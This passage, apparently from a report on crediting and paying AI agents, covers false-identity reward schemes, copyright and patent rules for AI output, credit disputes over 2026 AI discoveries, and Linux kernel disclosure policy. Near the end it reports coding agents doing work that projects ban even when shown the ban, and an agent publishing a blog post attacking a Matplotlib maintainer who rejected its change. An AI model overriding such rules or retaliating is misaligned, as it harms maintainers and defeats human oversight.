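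This network is expensive to use when people have few contacts. Chen, Wang and colleagues therefore propose a direct-referral scheme, which gives most of the money to the finder and the finder's immediate recruiter. Everyone else on the path gets a minimum payment. A middleman can create many identities, but only one can be the immediate recruiter. That recruiter's reward also shrinks the further down the path the answer is, so adding identities reduces it. A finder could still invent a chain of recruiters beneath her, so the scheme pays her at least as much if she doesn't.

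On a single chain, the expected cost of direct referral grows as n × h², where h is the number of levels searched. For a fair chance of success, h must grow in line with n, so the cost grows roughly as the cube of n. When n rises from 5 to 10, a cube grows 8-fold and a factorial 30,240-fold, so direct referral is much cheaper than prices. However, it resists false identities only while people don't know where the answer will turn up. It also suits finding things better than making them. In Ana's chain, most of the money would go to Dana and Chen, while Ben, who wrote the report, would get the minimum.

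Deposits make extra identities cost money. Suppose owners must pay a deposit for each AI agent in the market and get it back unless somebody shows that the agent is a false identity. Chen's only cost is the interest on the deposit unless he is caught. If he has a one in ten chance of being caught and keeps his $66.67 otherwise, the deposit on the second identity must be more than $600 to deter him. That is more than three times what he earns from the job, and honest small firms would have to find the same sum for every AI agent they register. A non-refundable registration fee would be simpler, but if it were low enough for newcomers to afford, Chen would soon earn it back over many jobs.

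Verifying who owns each AI agent addresses the problem directly. If each agent's registration names its legal owner, Ben can treat Chen's two agents as one participant, and Chen's share goes back to $183.33. But Chen could set up a second company, so the check has to identify the people who own the companies. These checks take time, may shut out newcomers and reveal the names of suppliers that middlemen prefer to hide.

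Software can instead try to guess which identities belong together, but bad guesses can make inventing identities more profitable. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* tests a detector that groups data providers whose contributions look alike. In one test, splitting into several identities multiplied an attacker's share by 1.603 under the ordinary Shapley value and by 1.844 with a badly tuned detector. The detector had merged independent providers into large groups, so the attacker, using several names, received several portions of a group's share.

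The same could happen to Dana. Suppose the software classifies Chen's two identities and Dana's AI agent as one firm. Ben alone can produce $400 and the group adds $600, so Ben gets $700 and the group gets $300. Splitting the group's share equally among the three names gives Chen $200 and Dana $100. Chen still profits from his false identity, and Dana loses a quarter of her share, even though the software was meant to protect her.

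*AgentValve* instead limits how much honest buyers can lose. Payments must travel over links between participants, each with a limited capacity, so the buyers' maximum total loss depends on the links that lead to the attackers, not on how many identities the attackers have. A payment ties up capacity until the sender reports how it went. This lets an attacker pose as a buyer, leave false complaints and use up capacity that honest participants need.

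### False identities and collusion

A payment scheme that penalizes people for inventing extra identities may give groups a reason to pose as a single participant. Tang and Zhang (2023) prove in *Collusion-proof And Sybil-proof Reward Mechanisms For Query Incentive Networks* that no balloon-type reward scheme can prevent both kinds of manipulation and still pay everyone on the path.

For the proof, suppose that someone who finds the answer alone gets W. In a chain of two, the recruiter gets A and the finder gets B. In a chain of three, the top person gets F, the middle person M and the finder L.

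1. A lone finder must not gain by posing as two people, so W is at least A + B.
2. In a chain of two, neither person must gain by posing as two, so A is at least F + M, and B is at least M + L.
3. Together, these mean that W is at least F + 2M + L.
4. Three people must not gain by posing as one, so F + M + L is at least W.

Steps 3 and 4 can both be true only if M is zero or less. So the middle person, Chen in Ana's chain, can't be paid anything and has no reason to pass the task on.

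The balloon scheme prevents collusion but not false identities: three people in a chain get $3,500 between them, while one person alone gets $2,000. Tang and Zhang also describe a scheme with the opposite strength. Each recruiter can again get half as much as the person below, but the finder's reward falls as the chain gets longer. With a budget of $2,700, the payments could be:

| People in the chain | Finder | Her recruiter | Next recruiter | Total |
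|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,700 | | | $2,700 |
| 2 | $1,800 | $900 | | $2,700 |
| 3 | $1,200 | $600 | $300 | $2,100 |

A lone finder gets $2,700. She gets the same total if she invents one recruiter, and $2,100 if she invents two. Two real people gain nothing by posing as one, but three can gain $600 between them if the finder gives her answer to the person at the top, who then claims to have found it alone.

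Unlike the balloon scheme, this scheme also gives a finder a reason to bypass her recruiter. A finder with one recruiter gets $1,800, but she would get $2,700 if she could sign up directly. Tang and Zhang's model rules this out by letting people join only through a referral, a rule that would be hard to enforce on a public website.

Tang and Zhang's compromise tolerates a little cheating through false identities and a little through collusion, where several people pose as one. The person in position i of a chain of n gets the budget multiplied by α^(n − i) ÷ (1 + α)^i, where the organiser chooses α between 0 and 1. With α at 0.5, one false identity raises a person's reward by about 17% and two raise it by about 3%, while three lower it by 19%. Groups of two or three lose money by colluding, but a group of four gains about 23%. A higher α means that only larger groups can profit from collusion,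 but it also makes false identities more profitable. Tang and Zhang argue that large groups are hard to organise because everyone has to strike a deal with people several steps away. That is plausible for people hunting balloons, but much less so for AI agents that can negotiate in seconds.

The proof assumes that false identities are free to create and that payment depends only on a person's position and the length of the chain, because the only contribution the organiser can see is finding the answer. Ben, however, can inspect the figures Chen's firm delivers and pay an agreed price for them, however many names are on the invoice. Verifying identities would also remove the false names, but it would not stop Chen and Dana, who are two real people, from agreeing to act as one.

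## Who counts as the author, inventor or discoverer of what agents produce?

Ben, Chen and Dana may disagree about whose report it is, however they divide the $1,000. Ana may want to stop a rival from copying it, and Ben may want to publish it under his own name. Copyright law, patent law and scientific journals each require a different human contribution, so a person can qualify under one set of rules but not another.

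| Rules | What makes someone the author or inventor | A person who only instructed an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| US copyright | Creating the words or images | Is not the author, according to the Copyright Office |
| US patents | Forming the idea of the complete invention | Is not the inventor if she only set the problem |
| UK copyright, for works with no human author | Making the arrangements needed to produce the work | May be the author |
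| Leading journals | Contributing, helping to write or revise, approving the text and answering for it | Is not an author unless she also does the rest |

### Who owns Ana's report?

The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register a US copyright for a picture, listing his software as its only author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court ruled that the Copyright Act requires a human author. The case ended in March 2026, when the Supreme Court declined to hear it. Thaler had also argued that he owned the picture as an employer owns what its staff produce, but the court held that this rule requires a human author too. Ben's firm therefore can't acquire copyright in a report its AI agent writes the way it can when its employees write one.

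Thaler argued that he was the author because he had built and used the software, but he raised this too late for the court to decide it. The US Copyright Office had already concluded in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (January 2025) that, with the tools then available, prompts alone do not give a person enough control to make them the author of the output. A prompt conveys ideas, which copyright does not protect, and the same prompt can produce many different results. A person can still hold copyright in their own text where it remains recognisable in the output, in their creative changes to the output, and in their creative selection or arrangement of AI-generated material.

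The artist Jason Allen challenges this view in *Allen v. Perlmutter*, which he filed in Colorado in 2024. He made a prize-winning picture with the image generator Midjourney, using at least 624 prompts by his count. The Office refused to register it because he would not disclaim the parts that Midjourney had generated. Allen argues that he had a picture in mind and kept correcting the software until it matched. The Office compares revising a prompt to rolling the dice again until a good number comes up. Both descriptions could fit the same 624 prompts, so the number of prompts seems less important than whether particular features of the picture can be traced to Allen's choices.

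Ana gave only one instruction, so she would not be an author even if Allen were right. If nobody at Ben's firm rewrote or rearranged what the AI agent produced, most of the report probably has no copyright owner in the United States. Nobody can own the sales figures or the news that hotels are about to change supplier, because both are facts. But if the freelancer wrote a paragraph about that news and Ben's agent copied her words, she would own the copyright in that paragraph unless she had signed her rights over to Dana's firm.

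Ana can still protect the report by keeping it secret, and Ben can promise not to sell it to anyone else. But his promise binds only him, so a competitor who obtained a copy lawfully could probably reuse most of the text.

The answer would be different under British law. Section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 defines the author of a computer-generated work with no human author as whoever made the arrangements necessary to create it. In *Nova Productions v Mazooma Games*, a video game case from the 2000s, the High Court held that the person who designed the game and wrote its rules, not the player, had made the arrangements for the images on the screen. By analogy, Ben's firm has a better claim than Ana because its engineers built the AI agent that wrote the report. Ana would need a written transfer to own the copyright in the report. By the same reasoning, the outside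 vendor that built Chen's AI agent might have a better claim than Chen to anything the agent wrote.

It isn't clear how far Ben could rely on this rule. Courts have seldom applied it, and modern copyright law generally requires a work to reflect its author's own creative choices, which is hard to apply to a work with no human author. In 2024 the British government asked whether it should abolish the rule.

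### Who invented the quieter grinder?

Suppose Ana also asks Ben's AI agent how to make her grinders quieter, and it designs a new burr, the part that crushes the beans. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), another of Thaler's cases, a federal appeals court ruled that only a human can be an inventor under US patent law. The inventor is the person who conceived the invention, meaning she formed a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working thing.

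In February 2024 the US Patent and Trademark Office told examiners to ask whether each named inventor had contributed significantly to an AI-assisted invention. It borrowed the courts' test for joint inventors, who must each contribute something significant relative to the whole invention and do more than explain what is already known. Under that guidance, giving the AI a problem was not enough, but designing a prompt to draw out a particular solution could be.

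The Office withdrew this guidance in November 2025. The new guidance treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment, and applies the joint-inventor test only when two or more people contributed to the invention. If one person works with AI, the test is whether she conceived the invention.

Ana would be the inventor if she had worked out the shape of the burr and used the AI agent only to calculate its dimensions, but not if she only asked for a quieter grinder. The case is harder if the agent presents a finished design and Ana understands it perfectly. She then has the complete idea in her mind, but she learned it instead of forming it, which probably should not make her the inventor. Comparing AI to laboratory equipment doesn't help much here, because equipment such as a microscope doesn't propose designs.

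If no person conceived the burr, nobody can get a US patent on it. Ana therefore has a reason to exaggerate her part, and examiners generally presume that an application names the right inventors. Her exaggeration might be discovered only years later, if a competitor she sued for infringement obtained the agent's logs.

### Who may sign a paper?

Scientific journals tie authorship to accountability. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose rules journals well beyond medicine follow, requires an author to meet four conditions:

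1. She contributed substantially to the design of the work, or to obtaining, analysing or interpreting the data.
2. She drafted the text or revised it critically.
3. She approved the final version.
4. She agreed to answer for all of it.

The committee excludes chatbots from authorship because they can't be responsible for a paper's accuracy and integrity. *Nature* and *Science* exclude them for similar reasons and require authors to disclose substantial use of AI.

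If Ben turned Ana's report into a paper, he could qualify as an author by helping to plan the research, revising the draft and taking responsibility for the result, even if his AI agent had written every sentence. Journal authorship is therefore easier for him to obtain than American copyright, but it carries more responsibility. The freelancer meets the first condition, so under the committee's rules Ben should give her the chance to revise and approve the text, though he can do so only if he knows she exists. This means he can't keep her off the paper simply by never showing it to her.

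### Ten thousand AI agents and the Navier–Stokes problem

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The problem is whether a flow that starts smoothly always stays smooth or can "blow up", meaning its speed grows without limit in a finite time. The institute accepts four forms of answer, two of which allow a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. OpenAI proved that a flow can blow up under such a force.

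OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's account. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, and they decided to try a new internal model on all the unsolved ones. They gave different versions of each problem to different groups of AI agents. After about 50 hours, a group of nearly 100 agents found a blowup with no outside force in the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without internal friction.

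The researchers then moved AI agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect each group's most useful findings for the other groups. A group of about 10,000 agents reached the proof 88 hours after the start. Another model took 17 hours to put it into a form that Lean, a program for checking proofs, could verify.

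The rumour was about Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at OpenAI's rival Anthropic. In August, with much help from AI, they had proved that the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth force. In Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*, Buckmaster says OpenAI heard of their progress and took up the same method. He says almost nobody else was using it, so he found it alarming that OpenAI's result was also "forced". He had also been putting drafts into Codex, but he says he doesn't know whether OpenAI used them and is not accusing anyone.

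OpenAI denies that its researchers or AI agents saw any of the pair's work before its release. At first it added that it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026) reports that OpenAI later ruled out any influence, including through training, from Buckmaster's Codex prompts of the preceding two months. That period includes the August breakthrough, but the project had lasted most of a year.

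Nothing published so far shows that OpenAI copied the pair's work. The smooth force is weaker evidence of copying than it seems, because it is part of the official problem and OpenAI says it assigned the forced and unforced versions to separate groups. A dated log of every prompt could confirm that separation, but it would not show what the model had learned in training. OpenAI says it offered to show the pair its prompts. Buckmaster has called for an independent investigation, which would be useful because OpenAI holds nearly all the evidence.

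### What the mathematicians are arguing about

If the idea matters most, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa in Madrid have a better claim than either team. Both teams relied heavily on a strategy the pair developed, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The strategy is to stack infinitely many well-behaved solutions so that the total blows up. By 2023 this worked for a version of the Euler equations, but it needed a force that was not smooth, and making the force smooth was the remaining step. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the Clay problem, calls Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

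The prompts also matter in deciding who gets credit. Buckmaster says OpenAI staff first told him the model had received only the problem statement. But OpenAI's published account describes people choosing the problems, dividing the AI agents into groups, deciding that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target and passing findings between groups. A head of laboratory gets credit for decisions like these. The rumour that Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved Navier–Stokes also influenced them, because people who believe a problem has just been solved have good reason to spend heavily on it. The rumour was false, but it helped to start the work, and no rule of authorship gives anyone credit for that.

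The computing budget also matters. At a news conference, OpenAI representatives said that a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million. Few universities could spend that on one theorem. If credit goes to whoever finishes first, a rich laboratory can wait for news of a promising approach and overtake the people who found it. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Live Science, fears that researchers will therefore stop sharing promising ideas.

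Checking is less of a problem, since both sides used Lean. A person still has to confirm that the statement Lean checked is the one mathematicians care about, but that is a much smaller job than refereeing a 166-page proof.

The two sides differ more in how they wrote up their results. Buckmaster and Alpöge had planned to spend weeks making their proofs readable, but they published early because of the rumours. Buckmaster apologised for one of the papers, which he called "AI slop". OpenAI's paper lists only the company as its author. *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), an essay signed by "a worried Belgian researcher", objects that this hides where the strategy came from and what the staff and the AI agents each did. It also means that no named person answers for the paper, although a journal would require one to.

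Authorship also came up in the private talks. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports Buckmaster's allegation that Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, wanted Alpöge removed as an author because he works for a competitor. Bubeck calls Buckmaster's allegations "false and inflammatory". If the allegation is true, removing Alpöge for that reason would have broken the journals' rules, which base authorship on a person's work, not their employer. Buckmaster also says that OpenAI offered to let him write the paper presenting its Navier–Stokes proof alone. That would have made him the sole author of a paper explaining a proof he hadn't found and, at that point, hadn't seen.

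The two sides agree on more than their quarrel suggests. OpenAI recognises that Buckmaster and Alpöge were first to prove blowup for the forced Euler equations. It claims the forced Navier–Stokes result but does not intend to claim the prize. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the Clay institute would in any case wait at least two years after publication. The institute's rules also let it recognise people whose earlier published work was crucial to a solution, so it could include Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

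In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge proved that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with no outside force. With Matei Coiculescu, they proved the same for the Euler equations. They used AI heavily, and Lean has checked both proofs. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) lists the results by how well people have digested them. The Euler proof comes first because people can read it. The Navier–Stokes paper still needs a professional write-up, but its strategy is clear. It computes an approximate solution, then proves that an exact one lies nearby.

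The last example is Alpöge's proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. An internal AI model produced the proof, which exists only as an enormous file of Lean code. Tao expects it to take some time to understand, but notes that there is at least a human author to help. So mathematicians still want an author who can explain a proof, even when software has found and checked it.

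### The CRISPR-like enzyme system

Also in September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents in its biology laboratory had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an unusual pattern in the DNA of viruses. The pattern pointed to an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, a bacterial defence that biologists have adapted to edit genes. *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026), a CNN story, reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, objected that it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work his team had shared with Claude.

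Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team can't access them, according to *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Irish Times. If that is right, the Copenhagen work could not have reached the AI agents through training on those transcripts or through the biology team. Mestre does not allege deliberate copying. He thinks it more likely that people guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

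This dispute therefore depends mainly on what the prompt said. If Anthropic's biologists told the AI agents which kinds of virus and pattern to look for, much of the credit belongs to those biologists. Their guidance could also explain the match without any leak, because two groups of specialists may well look in the same places. If the prompt only asked the agents to find something interesting, the software did more of the work and any person can claim less credit. Anthropic could help settle the dispute by publishing the prompt.

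The checking may matter more in the end. In early October nobody knew what the enzyme system does. Japanese researchers first reported the repeated DNA of CRISPR in 1987 without knowing its purpose, and Emmanuelle Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna won a Nobel Prize in 2020 for turning the system into a way of editing genes. Whoever works out what the new system does may likewise become better known than anyone who spotted the pattern.

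Copyright and patents wouldn't settle either dispute, because nobody can own a theorem or, in the United States, patent a natural stretch of DNA. Credit depends on what other scientists accept. Mestre would have a stronger claim if he had published a sealed commitment to his findings when he wrote them up, as Chen could do with Dana's name. The commitment would prove that he had the result by that date without revealing it to competitors, though it couldn't show whether anyone copied him.

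### Could a list of roles record all this?

Many journals ask authors to say who did what, using a standard list of 14 roles called CRediT (Contributor Roles Taxonomy). A paper can name several people for one role and mark each contribution as lead, equal or supporting. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper might use the list like this:

| Contribution | Closest CRediT role | Whom the list could name |
|---|---|---|
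| The strategy of building a blowup in layers | Conceptualization | Nobody, since Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa did not work on the paper |
| Choosing the problems and grouping the AI agents | Methodology; supervision | Particular OpenAI researchers |
| Finding the proof | Formal analysis | Nobody, unless a person did part of it |
| Paying for and providing the computers | Funding acquisition; resources | Whoever at OpenAI approved and arranged them |
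| Confirming that Lean checked the right statement | Validation | The person who compared the two |
| Turning the output into a paper | Writing | Whoever drafted or revised it |

Readers would learn much more from even this short list than from a company's name. They could distinguish the people who directed the AI agents from those who paid for them, and see whether anybody takes responsibility for the check.

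CRediT has gaps in the areas where disputes arise. It covers only people who worked on the paper, so outsiders' contributions have to be acknowledged in the citations, and nobody can cite a rumour or an unpublished draft. It also has no role for work that software did, as its "software" role is for people who write programs. And the authors fill in the list themselves, so it records what they agreed to say about one another, without dates or evidence.

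A journal could fix some of this by asking authors to state which AI systems did each part, what material people gave those systems, and when the first prompt was sent. The authors could keep the full logs private and show them to an editor if somebody objected. This could have shown Buckmaster what OpenAI's researchers asked their model for and when, though it would not have shown what the model had learned in training.

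Ben could put a similar list at the back of Ana's report, naming himself for planning the research, Dana's firm for the data and the freelancer for the investigation that found the warning about hotels. This would take him almost no effort, although Chen might object to Dana's name appearing in print.

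## What has open source learned about naming the person responsible?

A list of contributors at the back of Ana's report would show her who did what, but nobody on it would have vouched for their work. Some open-source projects, which publish code for anyone to use and improve, do ask people to vouch for what they submit. These projects receive changes from strangers, often passed along by several people, and they refuse a change until a person has signed a statement about where it came from.

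### The names on a code change

Most projects store their code in Git, a program that keeps a history of every change. Git calls a saved change a commit, and one commit can carry several kinds of name:

| Line | Whom it names |
|---|---|
| Author | The person who wrote the change |
| Committer | The person who added it to this copy of the code |
| Co-authored-by | Anyone else who helped to write it, including an AI agent if its tool adds the line |
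| Signed-off-by | A person who certifies that the project may use it |

In July 2026, for example, Christian Brauner sent a patch (a proposed change) to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. He wrote it and signed it off. Three other developers added lines to record their reviews, and Jonathan Corbet added a second sign-off when he accepted it. Anyone who dislikes the change can see who proposed, reviewed and accepted it.

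A sign-off refers to the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement that the Linux kernel's developers adopted in 2004, after the company SCO claimed that Linux contained its code. The signer certifies one of three things: they created the change at least in part and have the right to submit it, they based it on earlier work whose licence allows this, or they received it unaltered from someone who certified one of the three. The last option lets many people pass a patch along, each adding a sign-off.

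The certificate covers only the right to submit the code, so a person can sign it truthfully for a patch that doesn't work.

### The kernel's rule for AI

Late in 2025 the Linux kernel's maintainers, who decide which patches go in, agreed that a human must answer for every patch. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that they also agreed that purely machine-generated submissions were unwelcome and that they would ask people to disclose their tools. Sasha Levin, a kernel developer, wrote up these decisions as a policy, which came out with Linux 7.0 in April 2026.

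The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* document bars AI agents from adding a Signed-off-by line, because only humans can legally certify the origin of code. The person who submits the patch must review all the AI-generated code, make sure the licence allows it, sign it off and take full responsibility for it. This responsibility is broader than the Developer Certificate of Origin, because it also covers whether the code works.

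That part of the policy has stayed the same, but the rule for recording the tool has changed twice:

| Version | How a contributor records help from AI |
|---|---|
| Linux 7.0 | An Assisted-by line with the AI agent's name and the model's version, such as "Claude:claude-3-opus" |
| From July 2026 | "Assisted-by: LLM", whatever the model |
| Current | No special line, but a description of the tools used |

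In both earlier versions, contributors could also list specialised analysis tools on the line. Brauner, whose patch made the first change, argued that naming models gave software companies free advertising and maintainers almost no useful information. But with the shorter line, if one version of a model turned out to make a particular mistake, nobody could search the history for the patches it had helped to write.

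### Why the kernel gave up its AI tag

The day after Brauner's patch, Jeff Layton proposed dropping the tag altogether. He wrote that not everyone used it and that nobody had made clear what the information was for. Greg Kroah-Hartman, another senior maintainer, replied that he wanted the signal when he reviewed a patch, whatever people called it.

By October Levin himself was proposing to remove it. About 10% of the 18,533 commits in the coming version carried the tag, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026), but developers believed AI use was much more common. Some contributors hadn't heard of the rule and others ignored it on purpose, so a reviewer could infer very little from a missing tag. Kroah-Hartman now agreed with Levin.

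The rule was also hard to apply. On the Linux kernel mailing list, one developer pointed out that people can deny using AI even when a patch shows many signs of it, and that nobody can prove they used it. In another message, someone asked how much AI help should count, since a person might have a model write a patch in one go or check every line it wrote.

Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, objects to rules about tools in general. He thinks developers should understand their code, and that nobody can tell whether they do by asking which tools they used. He suggested sarcastically that the kernel project should also forbid compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine instructions, and make everyone write those instructions by hand. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a compiler carries out what the programmer wrote, whereas a language model may decide things the programmer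 never thought about. But a patch that its sender doesn't understand is a problem however they produced it. Laurent Pinchart, who argued against Torvalds, thought the project should still state clearly what it expects, even if some people won't comply.

The maintainers settled on a compromise. The kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* still ask contributors which tools they used, for which parts, and with what prompts. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, quotes a report saying this information should go in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches. Reviewers see it there when they need it, but the cover letter isn't part of the code's history. Someone who investigates a bug five years later will find the signer's name immediately but may have to search old emails to learn whether AI wrote the code.

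The blogger also worries about copyright. Purely AI-generated code has no copyright owner in the United States, so if nobody can tell which parts of Linux a model wrote, companies might escape the licence that obliges them to share their changes. This worry seems exaggerated, because a company that refused to share its changes would still be copying millions of lines that people wrote before these tools existed. The problem is more serious for a young project written mostly by AI.

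### Projects that ban AI contributions

Gentoo, which distributes a version of Linux, banned AI-generated contributions in 2024 over concerns about copyright, quality and ethics. NetBSD, another operating system, treats such code as "tainted" and requires written approval from its core developers.

Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, says that most open-source projects have banned or heavily restricted AI contributions. This seems to conflict with Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, a census of 22,854 popular and active projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. In October 2026, 26.3% of them had an instruction file for AI agents, as did 59.6% of the 89 most popular. Some of these files may be meant to keep AI agents out, and others may be only for the maintainers' own use, but almost all contain rules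 for doing the work.

A ban saves reviewers time, because they can close a submission without explaining what is wrong with the code. Like the kernel's tag, it relies on people to admit that they used AI, but it gives them a stronger reason not to. When kernel developers discussed a ban in 2025, Kees Cook called it "not useful, realistic, nor enforceable", according to the Linux news site LWN.

### Do AI agents follow a project's rules?

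People who send AI agents to work on a project may never read its rules. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, tested whether coding agents would find and follow the rules on their own. They gave four agents 106 real problems from 49 projects. Each project had a rule that agents should disclose AI help, run certain checks, leave a step to a human, or not contribute at all.

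The agents first worked without help. In some later runs, the researchers quoted the rule in a file that the agent loads automatically. In others, they told the agent afterwards which rule it had broken and gave it one chance to fix this. The ranges cover the four agents:

| Rule | Without help | Rule quoted | After one correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose AI help | 17–40% | 20–77% | 55–97% |
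| Run the required checks | 4–92% | 8–92% | 90–100% |
| Decline banned work | 0% | 0–10% | 0–23% |
| Leave a step to a human | 0% | Not measured | 0–33% |

According to the paper's summary, the help raised compliance to 77–100%, but that range combines disclosure with running checks. It also doesn't fit the weakest agent, GPT-5.3-Codex, which disclosed AI assistance in at most 60% of its runs, partly because it often named the wrong company as its maker.

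Most violations happened because the agent never looked at the project's rules. It opened the relevant file in only 12 of 347 unaided runs, not counting rules that it loaded automatically. But three of the four agents did the banned work every time even when they were shown the ban. Someone had asked for a fix, and the agents put that request ahead of the project's wishes. The samples are small, with about 30 runs per agent for a ban and only 9 or 10 for leaving a step to a human, and newer models may do better. For now, an operator should find out whether a project wants an AI agent before sending one. Checking takes a minute, so the operator would have little excuse for skipping it.

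### How often do people say that AI helped?

In *The AI Attribution Paradox*, Kraishan (2025) studied 14,300 commits and found that 13,617 mentioned AI. Of those, 4,215 (31.0%) included an explicit statement that AI had written or generated something.

Kraishan found the commits by searching for the names of AI tools, so the sample leaves out anyone who used AI without mentioning it, and the 31% can't be read as the share of AI users who admit it. The 69% who made no explicit statement also include people who weren't hiding anything, such as a programmer who wrote "Adding Copilot support" because that was the change.

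Of the commits that mentioned Claude, 80.5% credited it explicitly, compared with 9.0% of those that mentioned GitHub Copilot. Claude's coding tool adds a co-author line unless the user changes the setting, and much of the gap probably comes from this default rather than from users' honesty. Commits with explicit credit also drew a little more scrutiny, with 23% more questions and 21% more comments, but the comments were no more hostile.

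Some projects tell AI agents to leave out credit for AI. Among the instruction files in Zarzycki's census that had rules for commit messages, 7.4% prohibited crediting AI and 3.5% required it. Disclosure rules were different for pull requests, in which a contributor asks a project to accept a change. Of the files with rules for pull request descriptions, 5.7% required disclosure and 1.9% prohibited it. These percentages are rough because a language model sorted the rules, and its topic labels often differed from a human reviewer's. The pattern still resembles the kernel's compromise, in which reviewers learn about the AI but the permanent history needn't mention it. A missing co-author line may therefore mean only that the AI agent followed the project's instructions.

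### Can software recognise unlabelled AI code?

In *AgenTag*, Ghaleb (2026) trained software to tell AI agents' pull requests from people's after removing the tools' names and other obvious signs. With equal numbers of each, the software scored 0.89 out of 1 on F1, which combines how many AI pull requests it catches with how often the ones it flags are really AI-made.

Real projects don't receive equal numbers of AI-written and human changes, and the mix affects how often a detector's flags are right. Suppose a detector catches 89% of AI-written changes and wrongly flags 11% of human ones. If half of all changes are AI-written, 89% of its flags are right. If only 59 in 1,000 are, it flags about 53 of those and about 104 human changes, so about two-thirds of its flags are wrong.

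*Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well detectors can tell AI agents' commits from human ones. The researchers collected 7.8 million commits, and known AI agents made 5.9% of those in the test set. The best detector ranked a random AI commit as more likely to be AI than a random human one 86% of the time. But only 33.2% of the commits it flagged came from AI agents, and it missed half of the commits that AI agents made.

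Some of these apparent false alarms may have been correct, because "human" here means only that a commit carries no sign of AI. Ghaleb found that at least 5% of the supposedly human pull requests in another dataset disclosed an AI agent's help in their text.

The detectors rely mostly on how much an AI agent writes about its changes. A typical message from Claude's coding tool had 73 words, against 10 for a person in the same project. When Horikawa and colleagues compared commits of similar size, the same detector was only slightly better than guessing at recognising Claude's work (60%, against 50% for guessing). Anyone who wants to hide an agent's work can ask it for shorter messages.

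Maintainers can use such a detector to decide what to read first, but it would be unfair to accuse anyone based on its result alone. Horikawa and colleagues describe a media player project whose maintainer closed a pull request that added 8,770 lines, saying it was probably AI-generated. The contributor said that AI had only completed words while they typed. More than 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment, but this didn't prove who was right.

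### The attack on a Matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a small speed improvement to Matplotlib, a popular Python tool for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. The project requires that a human understand each change, and it had set this task aside for newcomers to learn on. The agent then looked into Shambaugh's past work and published a blog post that accused him by name of prejudice and of protecting his own position.

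At first nobody knew who was running the AI agent. It had its own GitHub account and website, and its operator could run the software on an ordinary computer, so there was no obvious company to ask. Shambaugh publicly asked the operator to come forward, and some days later the operator did, but anonymously. The operator described this as an experiment with very little supervision, and said they had given the software a personality that included strong opinions and not backing down, but had neither asked for the attack nor read it before it appeared.

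Even if all of this is true, it isn't much of an excuse. The operator didn't foresee this post, but somebody who tells software to stand its ground and lets it publish posts without reading them first can expect it to offend someone. In Thompson's terms, the operator's ignorance was negligent.

Matplotlib's rule protected its code because Shambaugh could refuse the AI agent's change without knowing whose it was. But a project can demand a name only from people who want something from it, and the agent didn't need Matplotlib's permission to publish a blog post, so the rule couldn't protect Shambaugh himself.

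The kernel also has to take the name in a sign-off largely on trust, because a sign-off is ordinary text and an AI agent could type an invented name. In April 2026 a contributor called Blake proposed an optional "Acted-By" line for the kernel, with a cryptographic signature over the code. Blake withdrew the idea after other developers pointed out that the signature would fail for most patches, because the code has changed by the time maintainers add them. In practice the kernel relies on maintainers knowing their regular contributors, which works less well when AI lets many newcomers send plausible patches.

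### What a signature is worth when nobody can read everything

The number of patches is growing. In November 2026 Torvalds said that AI-written fixes accounted for most of the progress in the latest kernel, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*. An engineer who signed off sixty such fixes in an eight-hour day would have eight minutes for each, if she did nothing else.

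Her signature still lets the maintainers know whom to ask when a fix breaks something, and they can stop accepting her work if she keeps sending bad fixes. But the signature no longer gives them much reason to believe that a person has understood the code.

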